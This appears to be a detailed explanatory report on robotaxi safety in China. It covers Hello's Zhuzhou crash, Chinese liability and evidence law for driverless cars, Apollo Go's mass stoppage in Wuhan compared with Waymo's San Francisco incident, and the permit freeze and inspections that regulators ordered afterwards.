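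Yu told Leiphone that people should judge a robotaxi company less by its fleet size than by the average distance its cars drive between human interventions. He says a leading company should average at least several thousand kilometres. For interventions needed to avoid a collision, he wants about 100,000 kilometres, which is more than Hello's entire fleet had driven by August 2025. These goals are demanding and more relevant to safety than the number of cars. But The Lowdown gives no current figure for Hello on either measure, so outsiders cannot tell how close it is to meeting them.

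Hello made its clearest organisational change on 27 November 2026, almost a year after the crash, when it created the post of chief safety officer. It appointed Liu Xingliang, a technology vice-president of the Hello group, to coordinate safety across vehicles, technology, systems and operations, according to ITBear's *哈啰Robotaxi设首席安全官 刘行亮统筹全流程安全* (2026). Having one person in charge could help in a case like the November collision, where both the car's behaviour and the staff's response needed attention. The post's effect depends largely on whether Liu can stop the cars or delay a launch when colleagues with targets to meet object. ITBear does not report whether Liu has that power.

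Chen Liteng, an analyst at the e-commerce research centre 网经社, thinks those targets are the underlying problem. He spoke to 赵 in September 2026, when Hello had just raised about $100 million (TechNode, *Hello Robotaxi raises about $100 million at nearly $3 billion valuation*, 2026). He said the company was good at attracting money and getting things done, but that its safety testing and its software's ability to handle unfamiliar situations had not kept up with its commercial pace. He thinks the rapid expansion typical of internet companies conflicts with the long testing that the industry needs. He advised Hello to slow its deployment and improve its handling of complex situations before competing on the number of cars.

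Chen studies digital services, not vehicle engineering, and the article quotes no test data from him. But Hello's timetable supports his point, since it went from founding a company to running a public trial in about two months. Hello's older business has also had problems. In March 2026 a state television programme exposed shops in its electric-bike rental business for removing speed limiters, and in April Beijing's transport authorities opened a case against Hello for putting out more shared bicycles than the city allowed. Neither case involved the robotaxi team, but both suggest that Hello has struggled to keep growth within safety and regulatory limits.

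Li Zhichao, the robotaxi business's chief financial officer, replied that Hello had built a comprehensive and reliable safety system. He cited the end-to-end model, the six backups, two streams of data for improving the software, and support from large AI models in the cloud. Chen had asked whether Hello had tested the system enough, but Li described only its design and gave no test results. Li also said that the company was not blindly expanding to more cities and would concentrate on places with mature policies and industries. Its plan for 2026 and 2027 still covers more than ten Chinese cities and three to five countries.

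## Who is liable when a car without a driver injures someone?

In China, the company running a robotaxi will most likely have to compensate anyone the car injures, although no national law spells this out. It is much less clear whom the authorities could punish. The Road Traffic Safety Law took effect in 2004, and legislators have since changed only individual provisions, according to Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law* (2026). Legislators wrote the law for vehicles with a person at the wheel. Drivers must stop after a collision, help the injured and call the police, and the police can fine them or take away their licences. If a robotaxi has nobody on board, no one is there to help the injured, and the police have no driver's licence to take away.

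A crash like the one in Zhuzhou raises separate questions about who was at fault, who pays the victims and whom the state can punish. For example, a company can owe compensation even if prosecutors have no individual to charge.

### How the police decide fault

Traffic police investigate a crash and issue a written determination, which sets out the facts, the causes and each party's share of responsibility. Courts treat it as evidence and usually give it great weight, though they can depart from it. You Yunting, a senior partner at the Shanghai DeBund law firm, told Zhou and Lin that responsibility for the Zhuzhou crash would depend on this determination.

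A car that fails to stop for a person on a crossing has broken the rules, whether a human or a computer was driving. Establishing why it failed to stop is harder when a computer was driving. Police can ask a human driver about speed, tiredness or phone use, but for a robotaxi they need the car's records and someone who can interpret them.

The victims' conduct also affects liability. If the person in the helmet was riding an electric scooter across the road in Zhuzhou, the police could find that person partly at fault, because Chinese traffic rules require riders to get off and push when they cross.

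### Who pays the victims

The car's compulsory liability insurer pays first, up to a fixed limit. Article 76 of the Road Traffic Safety Law governs the rest, and it favours pedestrians and riders of bicycles and scooters. The vehicle's side pays all of the remaining loss if the pedestrian did nothing wrong, and less if the pedestrian was partly at fault. Even if the vehicle's side was not at fault, it may owe up to 10 per cent, unless the pedestrian caused the collision on purpose.

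Suppose a pedestrian's losses exceed what compulsory insurance covers by 1 million yuan. The robotaxi's side would owe the full million if the pedestrian was not at fault, but no more than 100,000 yuan if the robotaxi's side was not at fault. A draft revision of the law would keep these rules, according to Newly Possible's *Draft Revision*, an unofficial English translation.

Article 76 refers only to the "motor vehicle party" and does not define who that is when nobody is driving. The clearest national answer is in the guide that Chinese ministries issued with their 2023 pilot scheme for Level 3 and Level 4 models. Under it, the operator pays whatever the vehicle's side owes, and can then recover money from the carmaker, the developer of the driving system, an equipment supplier or the safety operator if one of them was at fault.

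He Huan, a lawyer at the Beijing Lantai firm, expected the same order in Zhuzhou. Zhang reports his view that Hello must bear civil liability first, whether the cause was a system failure, a misjudgement by the algorithm or poor management. You also expects liability to fall on the operating platform, but only if the police find the car at fault. Their views differ little in practice when the victim is a pedestrian, because the vehicle's side may owe something even without fault, and the police finding mostly affects how much.

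Making the operator pay first also lets victims claim from the company whose name is on the car, since they can't tell who wrote its braking software or chose its maps.

Shenzhen has put a similar order of liability into local law. Its regulation on connected vehicles, in force since August 2022, makes the owner or manager of a fully automated car pay for a crash that happens with no driver present. They can then claim from the maker or seller if a defect caused the crash. But in the regulation, "fully automated" covers only cars that can drive on any road without human help, so a Level 4 robotaxi with an empty driver's seat does not clearly fit.

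### Did the national pilot cover Hello?

Zhang's report on the crash cites the pilot's requirement that operators buy at least 5 million yuan (about $700,000) of accident liability insurance for each vehicle, on top of the compulsory cover. The pilot does require this, but it almost certainly did not cover Hello's trial in Zhuzhou.

A carmaker and an operator must apply to the pilot together, and the government of the city where the cars will run must put its seal on the application form. Only models with product approval can then go on the road, as 段 and colleagues explain. Two Level 3 models received their permits in December 2025, according to a machine-written timeline attached to Caixin's *China's Top Court Rules Drivers Are Liable for Cars With Assistance Systems* (2026). Hello was already running Level 4 cars in Zhuzhou before then.

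Hello more likely operated under the separate 2021 national rules on road tests and demonstrations, under which cities organise the trials. Liyang, the other city where Hello's app offered rides, based its April 2025 trial rules on them, and Shenzhen based its draft test rules on them too. In the consultation draft of the 2021 rules, the company that applies for a road test is also responsible for it. He's conclusion about Hello therefore does not depend on the pilot, although the pilot's explicit right to recover money from suppliers may not apply.

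The difference probably matters little for insurance. The Beijing government's test rules, Shanghai's earlier trial rules and those of the Chongqing Economy and Information Technology Commission all require 5 million yuan of accident cover per vehicle, or a guarantee for the same amount. Zhuzhou probably set a similar condition, but press reports do not describe Hello's insurance policy.

If the insurance runs out, the victims depend on the operator's own money. Shantou's trial rules require applicants to be able to pay for the injuries and damage they might cause. Companies that run a demonstration together must also sign an agreement that divides liability among them. If Hello had a similar contract with whoever supplied its car and software, that contract could largely determine who ultimately pays, and it might never be made public.

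### Proving a defect with the company's own data

The victims could also claim that the car was a defective product, and Hello could use the same argument to recover money from a supplier. Mr. You said that civil claims might fall under product-quality law, and that technology suppliers could face further liability if they knowingly deployed defective systems. But he added that this is hard to prove, because the evidence is in internal data that outsiders can rarely get.

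Chinese law treats a product as defective if it is unreasonably dangerous or fails a safety standard that applies to it. In December 2025 China had no mandatory standard for automated driving, so a claimant in the Zhuzhou case could not prove a defect by showing that the car had failed one. They would have to show that the software drove worse than people could reasonably expect and that this caused the injuries. Most of the evidence for that would be in the car's logs, not in video filmed from the pavement.

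Hello itself might have trouble getting this evidence. If the car ran Baidu's software, Hello might need Baidu's help to read the logs, and Baidu would be the company it wanted to recover money from.

The pilot scheme deals with this problem by setting deadlines. After a crash, the carmaker and operator have two hours to upload video to a local government platform, normally covering at least the 15 seconds before the crash and the five seconds after it. They then have three working days to give the police a report and data on the car, its driving system, its surroundings and any faults. A company that withholds this information, or hands it over late without good reason, bears responsibility for the accident. This removes much of the advantage of withholding information, although a company could still provide everything required without revealing why its software made a particular choice.

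Hello was probably not subject to these deadlines, but regulators are proposing wider powers. A 2026 consultation draft from the Ministry of Public Security would state explicitly that police may obtain automated-driving records from companies as evidence. The draft traffic law contains a similar power and would require manufacturers to cooperate with investigations.

These powers help the police more than the victims. Under the draft law, the people involved in a crash would receive copies of any technical reports and then have three days to request a second examination, which is very little time to find an engineer who can challenge a report on driving software. The draft's chapter on automated vehicles does not give victims a right to the underlying data.

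Zheng Fei, a professor of evidence law who advised the government on the autonomous driving provisions, warned in Sixth Tone's *China Moves to Address Self-Driving Cars in National Law* (2026) that carmakers could tamper with their systems after an accident to avoid liability. He wants clearer rules on how long companies must keep data and how they must protect it from alteration.

### Whom can the state punish?

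The pilot scheme's procedure for ordinary traffic violations relies on a safety operator in the driver's seat, so it does not help when the seat is empty. Police first deal with the operator under existing law, then turn to the companies involved if they can establish that the driving system was responsible.

The draft law would make a vehicle's manufacturer or importer responsible for violations committed while the automated system is driving, unless it can prove that the system had nothing to do with them. This rule fits carmakers that develop their own software better than it fits Hello's arrangement, in which Dongfeng Nissan builds the HR1 and Hello develops the software that drives it. On a plain reading, Dongfeng Nissan would be responsible if an HR1 ran a red light. The Ministry of Public Security and other departments would still have to write detailed rules on handling violations,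 and those rules could address such partnerships.

A criminal case would be harder. The usual charge after a serious crash is causing a traffic accident, which requires a person who broke traffic rules. Under a Supreme People's Court interpretation from 2000, prosecutors generally must also show that the crash killed at least one person or seriously injured at least three, and that the accused bore full or main responsibility. One serious injury can be enough with an aggravating factor, such as drink-driving or knowingly driving a vehicle with faulty safety equipment. No reports mention a death in Zhuzhou, so even a sober human driver who was entirely at fault might have escaped this charge.

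For a robotaxi, prosecutors could look instead at the people behind the service, such as a remote operator who ignored a warning or a manager who kept cars running despite a known fault. The collision on 28 November could matter because it gave Hello a reason to check its cars eight days before the crash on 6 December. But nobody outside the company and the investigation knows whether it revealed a fault that also contributed to the crash.

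### A ruling about a sleeping driver

In February 2026 the Supreme People's Court published a case on the liability of drivers who use driver assistance. A man named Wang turned on his car's driver assistance after drinking. He used an illegal device to defeat the system that checks whether a driver is paying attention, then moved to the passenger seat and fell asleep. The car stopped near his destination and blocked the road, and passers-by called the police. Wang was convicted of dangerous driving and sentenced to a month and 15 days' detention and a fine of 4,000 yuan, according to Xinhua's *China's top court clarifies driver liability in cases involving assisted driving tech* (2026).

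Wang's case is one of the court's guiding cases, which lower courts are supposed to follow in similar disputes. The court holds that an assistance system does not replace the driver, who stays fully responsible even after leaving the driver's seat. Caixin's timeline lists Wang's system as Level 2, which requires a person to remain responsible throughout.

A robotaxi passenger has no such duty. Wang chose to drive, started the system and disabled a safeguard, whereas a passenger only orders a ride. The case also involved no collision or injury, so the court did not have to decide who compensates a victim or whether a company's software was defective.

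A prosecutor might try to extend the ruling to remote operators, since the court held that someone can be the driver without sitting in the driver's seat. The comparison is weak because Wang was responsible for one car and deliberately avoided supervising it, while a remote operator may be watching several cars and may be unable to steer or brake any of them. The argument would be stronger against an operator who had taken direct control of the car before it hit someone.

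### What the draft law leaves open

The legislature invited comments on the draft law until 26 September 2026, according to MLex's *China seeks feedback on road-safety law revision covering autonomous vehicles* (2026), and had not passed it by November. Even if the law passes, its new duties would not normally apply to a crash that happened in December 2025.

The draft makes manufacturers or importers responsible for traffic violations that happen while the automated system is active. Yicai's *China Revises Its Road Traffic Safety Law to Include Self-Driving* overstates this by reporting that they will be responsible for accidents. The draft's article on compensation still refers only to the "motor vehicle party", so a carmaker could be held responsible for the violation while a robotaxi company paid the victim. Zheng thinks the draft still leaves gaps on compensating victims, on defective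 products and on criminal charges.

He also points to the moments when control passes between the system and a person. An expert who spoke to Yicai raised the related case of a system disengaging just before a crash. The person in the driver's seat of a private car would then be driving, but an empty robotaxi could pass control only to a remote operator, if there was one who could drive the car. Hello's customer service said a safety operator had intervened in the 28 November collision. If the draft law had applied, the manufacturer's responsibility for any violation could have depended on whether the operator took over before or after the impact.

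## What went wrong in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, and how did it differ from Zhuzhou?

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on roads across Wuhan and stayed there. Some were on fast elevated roads, where passengers waited for up to about two hours and other drivers ran into the stationary cars. Police reported no injuries, and their initial finding was "system failure." Most later accounts attribute the failure to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud computers. This explanation is plausible but not established.

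### The evening of the outage

Police published a short notice the next day, which Liu and Chen (2026) reported in *Wuhan police rescue passengers stranded in robotaxis*. According to the notice, the 122 traffic emergency line began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March about several Apollo Go cars stuck in the middle of the road. Police and Apollo Go staff got every passenger out, and nobody was hurt. The police said they were still investigating the cause. Transport officials also went to the scene, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026).

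The number of cars is less certain. Liu and Chen wrote that officials had not announced a number. According to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), the figure of at least 100 comes from a traffic police officer in a video published by the Shanghai news outlet The Paper. AP (2026) attributes "more than 100" to the police statement, probably because it combined the police notice with the video. Information Age's *System malfunction leaves robotaxis stranded in traffic* gives the number as "hundreds", which the other reports do not support.

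The share of the fleet that stopped is also unclear. Tech Brew puts Baidu's Wuhan fleet at over 1,000 cars, while AP mentions only hundreds. If the higher figure is right, about nine in ten cars did not stop on the road, though many of them may have been parked or charging. Knowing how many cars kept driving would help identify the cause, because a fault in a service that every car needs should stop all of them, whereas a fault in one group of servers or one software version would stop only some.

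The car doors generally opened, although many reports describe the passengers as trapped. The passengers' situation depended more on where their car had stopped. One passenger's car stuttered as it set off, turned a corner and stopped, according to an interview quoted by Consumer Daily in *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (消费日报, 2026). The screen showed a message reporting a driving system fault and saying that staff would arrive in about five minutes. Nobody had come after ten, so the passenger pressed the SOS button. An agent answered within seconds, blamed a network fault and offered a refund, and the passenger got out and left.

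Passengers whose cars stopped on elevated roads had nowhere to go. Lu Guanggu told Jiemian News reporter Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, that his car stopped on the Third Ring Road and a trip that normally takes 20 minutes took nearly two hours. The app still showed the trip as under way. Insurance Journal's *Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers* reports that a passenger who spoke to Bloomberg needed more than a dozen calls over 30 minutes to reach customer service, and the agent asked him to stay in the car. After an hour he called the police, who found someone to drive the car to a safe place. Gizmodo's *Getting Stuck Inside a Glitching Robotaxi Is a Whole New Thing* mentions another passenger whose car repeatedly displayed a warning not to open the door.

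The emergency buttons worked for only some people. Futurism's *Reality Brake Check* reports that one user pressed SOS in the app and got a message that the function was unavailable. It also describes a student and her friends who spent half an hour trying to reach customer support, then gave up and left their unlocked car.

Meanwhile, other drivers were hitting the stopped cars. Carscoops describes dashcam footage of an SUV running into a robotaxi in the centre lane of a wide highway. The front of the SUV was badly damaged, and its driver said there had been no time to react. At least two other collisions happened that day. Staff and police emptied the cars one by one and towed them away, and the last passengers were out by the early hours of 1 April, according to TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026).

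### What may have stopped the cars

A robotaxi steers and brakes with its own computer, but it also depends on services outside the car. Tech Brew lists routing, navigation and remote assistance, which robotaxi companies run for the whole fleet on shared cloud computers. If one of these services failed in Wuhan, the sequence was probably something like this:

1. The car stopped receiving something it expected, such as map data or a regular signal from the control centre.
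2. Its monitoring software registered a fault, perhaps after waiting a few seconds for the signal to return.
3. The car entered a minimal risk condition, which here meant stopping where it was with its hazard lights on.
4. It showed the passenger a message to stay inside and waited for staff to clear the fault remotely or come in person.

This works well enough with a single car, but with 100 cars the last step fails. If ten agents each need ten minutes per passenger, the last ten of 100 callers wait an hour and a half. These numbers are illustrative, because Baidu's staffing that night is not public, but waits of about that length fit the passengers' accounts. Recovery crews would also have had to drive through the traffic jams that the stopped cars had caused. And if the connection to the cars had failed, no number of remote staff could have restarted them.

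Some evidence suggests a network fault. The agent mentioned one, and about half an hour after Lu's car stopped, an automated voice in the car also gave a "network issue" as the cause. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that so many cars stopping together pointed more to a breakdown in communication with Baidu's systems than to a failure of the driving software.

Zhu's reasoning makes sense, but other shared faults would also stop many cars at once, such as a faulty update or a bad map sent to the whole fleet. Apollo Go had suspended service in August 2024 because of a map fault, according to 消费日报. The analysts TechNode cites said either a cloud communication problem or a flaw in the system's algorithms could have been the cause. An agent on a busy help line may also have blamed the network without knowing the cause.

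Some passengers' accounts are hard to reconcile with a complete loss of contact. A few SOS calls went through, and people in the stopped cars could make calls and post videos, so the public mobile network was at least partly working. If communication did fail, the fault was more likely in Baidu's own systems or in the cars' link to them. However, the SOS calls may have used a separate connection.

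By the summer, articles were presenting the cloud explanation as fact. 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉"趴窝"百日* (2026), a commentary published on the hundredth day after the outage, says that an interrupted link to the cloud platform triggered the stop, but it gives no source and so does not strengthen the explanation.

An official at Wuhan's transport bureau told reporters on 2 April that the authorities would publish their findings and the changes they had required. On 5 September, 消费日报 reported that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had fixed, and had not answered questions the newspaper sent on 26 August. 潮涌AI's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), a detailed analysis of Apollo Go's business from late November, cites no official finding on the cause either.

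### Waymo's stoppage in San Francisco

AP called the Wuhan outage the first mass shutdown of robotaxis reported in China. A similar shutdown had happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut put out the traffic lights and many of Alphabet's Waymo robotaxis stopped and blocked traffic.

Tech Brew gives the fullest explanation. Waymo designed its cars to cross junctions with dead traffic lights on their own, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff first. During the power cut, a large number of cars sent these requests at the same moment. The mobile network was also down, so the requests and answers had trouble getting through, and the cars waited.

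In San Francisco, an obvious outside event set off the problem. No report from Wuhan mentions a power cut or any other outside trigger, so the fault probably began in Apollo Go's own systems. The cars also stopped in different kinds of places. Drivers approaching a junction with no working lights are already slowing down and looking around, but drivers on an elevated expressway do not expect a stationary car ahead.

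In both cities, though, the company seems to have planned its human help for occasional problems in individual cars. A check that takes a remote operator a few seconds adds little delay on a normal day, but it can paralyse a fleet when every car needs one at once. One remedy in San Francisco is to let cars proceed without confirmation once the company knows the lights are out across a district. That would not have helped in Wuhan if the cars had lost contact with the company altogether.

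An industry insider told The Paper that the Wuhan cars had probably stopped as a deliberate safety measure, and compared this with what Waymo's cars did in December. Even if the engineers intended the cars to stop, it is unclear whether that was the right thing to do on a ring road.

### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping is the safest response when a car can no longer perceive its surroundings or control its movement. On a quiet street it also does little harm, because traffic is slow, other drivers can steer around the car, and the passenger can step onto the pavement.

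Drivers approaching a stopped robotaxi have much less time to react on a fast road. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard on dry asphalt needs about 26 metres to stop from 40 km/h, but about 69 metres from 80 km/h. At night, or behind a larger vehicle that suddenly changes lane, the driver may not see the robotaxi in time to stop. A collision at 80 km/h also releases four times as much energy as one at 40 km/h. Hazard lights help, but the Wuhan cars had theirs on and drivers still hit some of them.

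Whether a car should stop at once therefore depends on what has failed as well as where it is. Pony.ai's design, for example, reserves stopping in the lane for serious faults. A car that has lost its connection but still has working cameras, lidar and brakes should usually be able to reach the hard shoulder or the next exit. Zhu said the affected cars should ideally have pulled over.

At least one of the cars may have been able to move off the main carriageway. Lu told Wang that his car did so once the in-car SOS system finally responded. The car's motor and steering clearly worked, and either its driving software or a remote operator must have been able to use them. If the software was driving, the car probably had no technical need to wait on the main carriageway.

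If a disconnected car keeps driving and meets a second problem, such as a closed exit, nobody can help it. Engineers can limit this risk by letting the car drive only a short distance at reduced speed. They also have to decide what it should do on a long bridge with no hard shoulder, where every stopping place is bad.

China's mandatory safety standard for automated driving, which its drafters completed in June 2026, addresses part of this problem. *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* (王, 2026) explains that under the standard, a Level 4 car may receive remote assistance but must not depend on it to drive. If communication fails, the car must handle the situation with its own systems, for instance by making a safe stop. Based on this summary, a car that stops in the middle lane of an expressway might still comply, depending on how regulators interpret "safe".

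### One car that hurt people, and a fleet that hurt nobody

In the Wuhan outage, about 100 cars stopped moving and nobody was injured, whereas in the Zhuzhou crash one moving car put two people in hospital. Baidu probably supplied the Zhuzhou car too, but no report suggests that the same fault caused both events.

The Zhuzhou crash raises doubts about how well a single robotaxi detects people and brakes for them, while the Wuhan incident raises doubts about the systems the whole fleet shares and the company's emergency plans. A company could do well on one and badly on the other. For example, Apollo Go's cars might drive for years without hitting anyone and still all stop together because of one server.

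The lack of injuries in Wuhan was also partly luck. The SUV driver could have been going faster, or a passenger could have tried to walk across three lanes. The outage may therefore have been more dangerous than its outcome suggests, though the Zhuzhou crash did far more harm.

The remedies differ as well.

| Remedy | A crash like the one in Zhuzhou | An outage like the one in Wuhan |
|---|---|---|
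| Better detection of people, and lower speeds on wet roads | Likely to help | No effect |
| A safety operator in the car | Could brake, if quick enough | Could drive the car out of traffic |
| More remote operators | Little help, since a collision takes seconds | Shorter waits, if the connection works |
| Ability to reach a safe place without a connection | No effect | Likely to help, if the driving system still works |
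| A second mobile connection | No effect | Helps if the first connection fails, but not if the company's servers do |
| Separate servers for different parts of the fleet | No effect | Fewer cars stop at once |
| Trying new software on a few cars first | Fewer cars share a new fault | The same, if an update caused the outage |

A safety operator is the only remedy listed that could help directly in both cases, but it is also the one robotaxi companies most want to remove, because paying someone to ride in the car takes away much of its cost advantage over an ordinary taxi. Hello's HR1 already has one of the other remedies, a second mobile connection.

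Some remedies also conflict. Having a car stop whenever it is unsure makes it less likely to hit someone, but a fleet of such cars will block the road more often. ETNews's *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태* (2026), drawing on the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr, makes the related point that a stop can be correct for each car and still endanger a city's traffic when dozens of cars stop together.

The Cruise robotaxi did further harm by pulling over after its crash, whereas the cars in Wuhan stayed where they were when many of them probably should have pulled over. A fixed rule to stop at once, or to pull over, would have helped in only one of these cases, so a safe robotaxi has to choose between the two based on the situation.

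### The return of service

Early reports conflict on whether Apollo Go was running in Wuhan. Customer service confirmed on 1 April that Apollo Go had suspended rides citywide, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). But customer service also told Wang that operations had resumed, and TechNode reported on 2 April that Apollo Go was "gradually resuming services" after a citywide suspension.

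Some cars may have returned briefly. 王 wrote on 26 June that residents had last seen one on the road almost two months before, which would mean late April. But 王 also placed the outage almost two months before, though it was nearly three, so the column's dates are unreliable. 数智研究社 describes an unbroken suspension from 1 April. By late June residents were finding rows of the cars under covers in out-of-the-way car parks. The app still listed Wuhan as an open city, but anyone who tried to book saw a message that no cars were free.

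Apollo Go also suspended service in several other cities, some of which recovered sooner than Wuhan. By late June it was operating normally in Suzhou, Chongqing, Chengdu and Shenzhen, according to 王, but not yet in Nanjing or Hefei. Returning cars carried new safety cards showing passengers where to find the emergency door release and the escape hammer. The cards would help passengers leave a damaged car, but the main difficulty in Wuhan had been the traffic outside.

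Many Wuhan residents wanted the service back, partly because a ten-kilometre ride cost 4 to 16 yuan, compared with 18 to 30 in an ordinary taxi. But some drivers said the roads were clearer without it. One passenger who had been stuck on an elevated road and received only a half-price coupon as compensation was reluctant to ride again.

On 3 August 凤凰网科技 reported that people could again hail cars in the economic development zone and the districts of Caidian and Hanyang. 消费日报 reported that users in the development zone completed trips, while some in Caidian could place an order but waited a long time without getting a car. It cited industry analysts who saw the service as a cautious trial on simpler suburban roads, away from the crowded centre.

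That month Apollo Go also changed its terms of use. The new terms, effective from 18 August, describe the technology as still being tested and list network faults, interrupted communication, hacking and power failures among the known risks, which users accept by ordering a ride. The terms warn passengers that an outage could happen again, but they would probably not protect Baidu if an outage injured a passenger, because under China's Civil Code a contract cannot exclude liability for physical injury to the other party.

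Apollo Go's status in Wuhan in late 2026 is less clear than the August reports suggest. According to 潮涌AI, around the time of Baidu's quarterly results on 16 November, local authorities told a resident that Apollo Go was conducting road tests in the development zone to prepare for a phased return to commercial trial service. That sounds like an earlier stage than the rides people took in August. Those rides may have counted officially as tests, or Apollo Go may have cut the service back again. 潮涌AI also writes that service had gradually resumed in some areas. Either way, almost eight months after the outage, Apollo Go had at most a limited service in Wuhan's outer districts, and Baidu did not mention the city when it described its robotaxi progress in the results.

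## What did regulators do after each event?

After the Zhuzhou crash, the authorities reportedly asked robotaxi companies for safety reports but went on issuing permits. After the Wuhan outage, three national ministries told local governments to inspect their own test programmes and announced the inspections publicly. New Level 4 permits also reportedly stopped for two to three months, but the evidence for this comes from unnamed sources, and searches found no published order.

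### A request for reports in December 2025

Within three days of the Zhuzhou crash, the authorities had asked every robotaxi operator to report on its system safety and accident response, according to the machine-written summary of Caixin's 9 December article. The summary does not name the authority. A request to every operator suggests a national ministry, since each city supervises only the companies on its own roads, but several cities could have asked at about the same time. Searches found neither the request nor any company's answer. If the summary is right, Baidu had to describe its emergency procedures to officials almost four months before its cars stopped in Wuhan.

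The crash does not seem to have slowed approvals outside the two cities where Hello's service stopped. On 15 December the industry ministry approved China's first two Level 3 models, the Deepal SL03 and a version of the Arcfox Alpha S, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. Level 3 cars still need a driver, so their approval is only weak evidence of how officials felt about robotaxis.

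A month after the crash, Shanghai set the same kinds of growth targets that cities had set before it. On 7 January 2026, three city departments issued an action plan for automated driving that called for Level 4 taxis, buses and heavy trucks to operate at scale by 2027. The plan's targets for that year include more than 6 million passenger trips and 2,000 square kilometres open to automated vehicles. Jin (2026), in *Shanghai Unveils New Action Plan to Boost Mass Production*, reported that the city also wanted mass production of Level 4 cars to begin in 2027.

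Nearly four months after the Zhuzhou crash put two people in hospital, Hangzhou was still willing to let the ride-hailing company CaoCao test robotaxis with nobody on board, not even a safety operator. OECD's *CaoCao Inc. Begins Unmanned Robotaxi Road Testing in Hangzhou* (2026) is dated 1 April, the morning after the Wuhan outage began, so the city had probably made its decision before the outage.

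On 28 February 2026, between the two events, the Ministry of Public Security issued one national standard for test cars, GA/T 2388-2026. It sets out how automated vehicles should behave in traffic during road tests and demonstrations. It has applied since 1 July, but only as a recommended standard. Standards usually take many months to write, so work on it probably began before the crash.

### The meeting of 14 April

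Regulators responded faster and much more publicly to the Wuhan outage. Two weeks later, on 14 April 2026, departments of the industry, public security and transport ministries met to discuss road tests and demonstrations. CGTN's *China urges orderly road testing of intelligent connected vehicles* (2026) describes the result as a nationwide campaign of self-inspection and rectification.

According to the fuller account in Internet Info Agency (2026), the ministries told local authorities to assess their programmes in light of recent safety incidents and to identify and correct the main problems. Local authorities also had to improve their management policies, supervise the whole testing process and strengthen emergency response. The last requirement was particularly relevant to Wuhan, where many passengers had waited a long time for help.

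In a Bloomberg report of 29 April, carried by The Star as *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, sources described what appears to be the same meeting, between the ministries and officials from cities that had robotaxis or automated-driving pilots. The sources said that the outage had alarmed the authorities and that the inspections were meant to prevent similar incidents.

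This approach relied on city governments to inspect programmes they had spent years promoting. A city that had competed to attract robotaxi companies had little reason to report that it had let them expand too quickly. The published accounts of the meeting include no checklist, deadline or passing standard, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding the inspections were.

The ministries also said they would create a system for evaluating the technology's maturity and safety at the national, local and company levels, which could eventually provide a more independent check. Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2026), an entry in a database of technology policy, lists the measures as "under deliberation" and adds that the ministries planned rules on liability. In September nine government agencies issued a development plan for the industry up to 2030, which again called for ways to assess technical maturity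 and safety. Searches found no published version of the three-level system.

### What the permit freeze stopped

None of the published accounts of the April meeting mentions a halt to permits. That news came from Bloomberg on 29 April. Its sources said that China had suspended new licences for Level 4 vehicles, which prevented companies from doing three things:

- adding robotaxis to their existing fleets
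- starting new test projects
- expanding to new cities

The sources did not know how long the suspension would last. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and the three ministries did not respond to either news agency's questions.

Existing services could continue, except for Apollo Go's in Wuhan. Pony.ai said its robotaxis were running normally in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen, and that its preparations in Changsha and Hangzhou were on schedule. WeRide said its Chinese services were also running normally, over an area of more than 1,000 square kilometres. Both statements are consistent with the reported freeze, because a company can keep carrying passengers and preparing for new cities while it waits for permits.

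Pony.ai's and WeRide's fleets both grew, which is harder to explain. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese robotaxi firms expand fleets despite regulatory pause*, a summary of a Caixin report, Pony.ai had more than 1,700 vehicles on 24 May, up about 250 from two months earlier. WeRide's fleet in China grew by about 200 between late March and the end of April, to roughly 1,000.

The exact start date of the freeze is not public, so WeRide may have added most of those cars before it began. Pony.ai's count extends to almost four weeks after Bloomberg's report, but it may include cars that already had permits, were waiting for them or were abroad. The figures therefore don't disprove the freeze, but they suggest that it took time to affect fleet sizes. Pony.ai was confident enough to raise its end-of-2026 target from 3,000 cars to 3,500.

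Local governments also kept writing rules for more ambitious services. On 30 April, the day after Bloomberg's report, Shenzhen's Pingshan district published measures that allow paid pilot services with no one in the driver's seat. On 6 May, Chongqing issued trial rules for testing vehicles at Level 3 and above on motorways. These rules do not give any company a permit, but local officials would have had little reason to issue them if they had expected a long freeze.

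An earlier freeze on approvals had been short. According to Bloomberg, regulators stopped approvals for several months from late 2024, after protests in Wuhan over taxi drivers' jobs, and resumed them in early 2025. Both freezes followed trouble with Baidu's cars in Wuhan, though the first was a response to public anger about jobs rather than a technical failure.

### The return of permits

Bloomberg reported in July, citing unnamed sources, that the industry-wide review had ended in late June and some cities were gradually issuing permits again (The Star, *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze*). One of the first permits went to Momenta, a Chinese developer of self-driving software, for trials in Shenzhen. Neither the government nor Baidu had explained the outage by then. Officials may have known the cause and been satisfied with Baidu's repairs, but searches turned up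 no published findings from the review, so other companies' passengers could not know whether they might face a similar outage.

Shenzhen amended its regulation on connected vehicles on 25 May, during the freeze, and the new version took effect on 1 July. Bloomberg reported that the city used the amendment to lower barriers to entry and explore opening all of Shenzhen to robotaxis. A draft of the city's revised testing rules, public before the outage, already supported opening entire districts and having districts recognise each other's test results. The final version of those rules took effect on 1 June.

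*CaoCao begins Robotaxi testing without onboard safety operator on public roads* (Monika, 2026) reports that CaoCao started these tests in Hangzhou on 27 July. The company had received permission in the spring. The freeze may have delayed the tests, or the company may have needed the time to prepare. The cars stayed in one district, took ride requests only from designated stations and ran under remote supervision.

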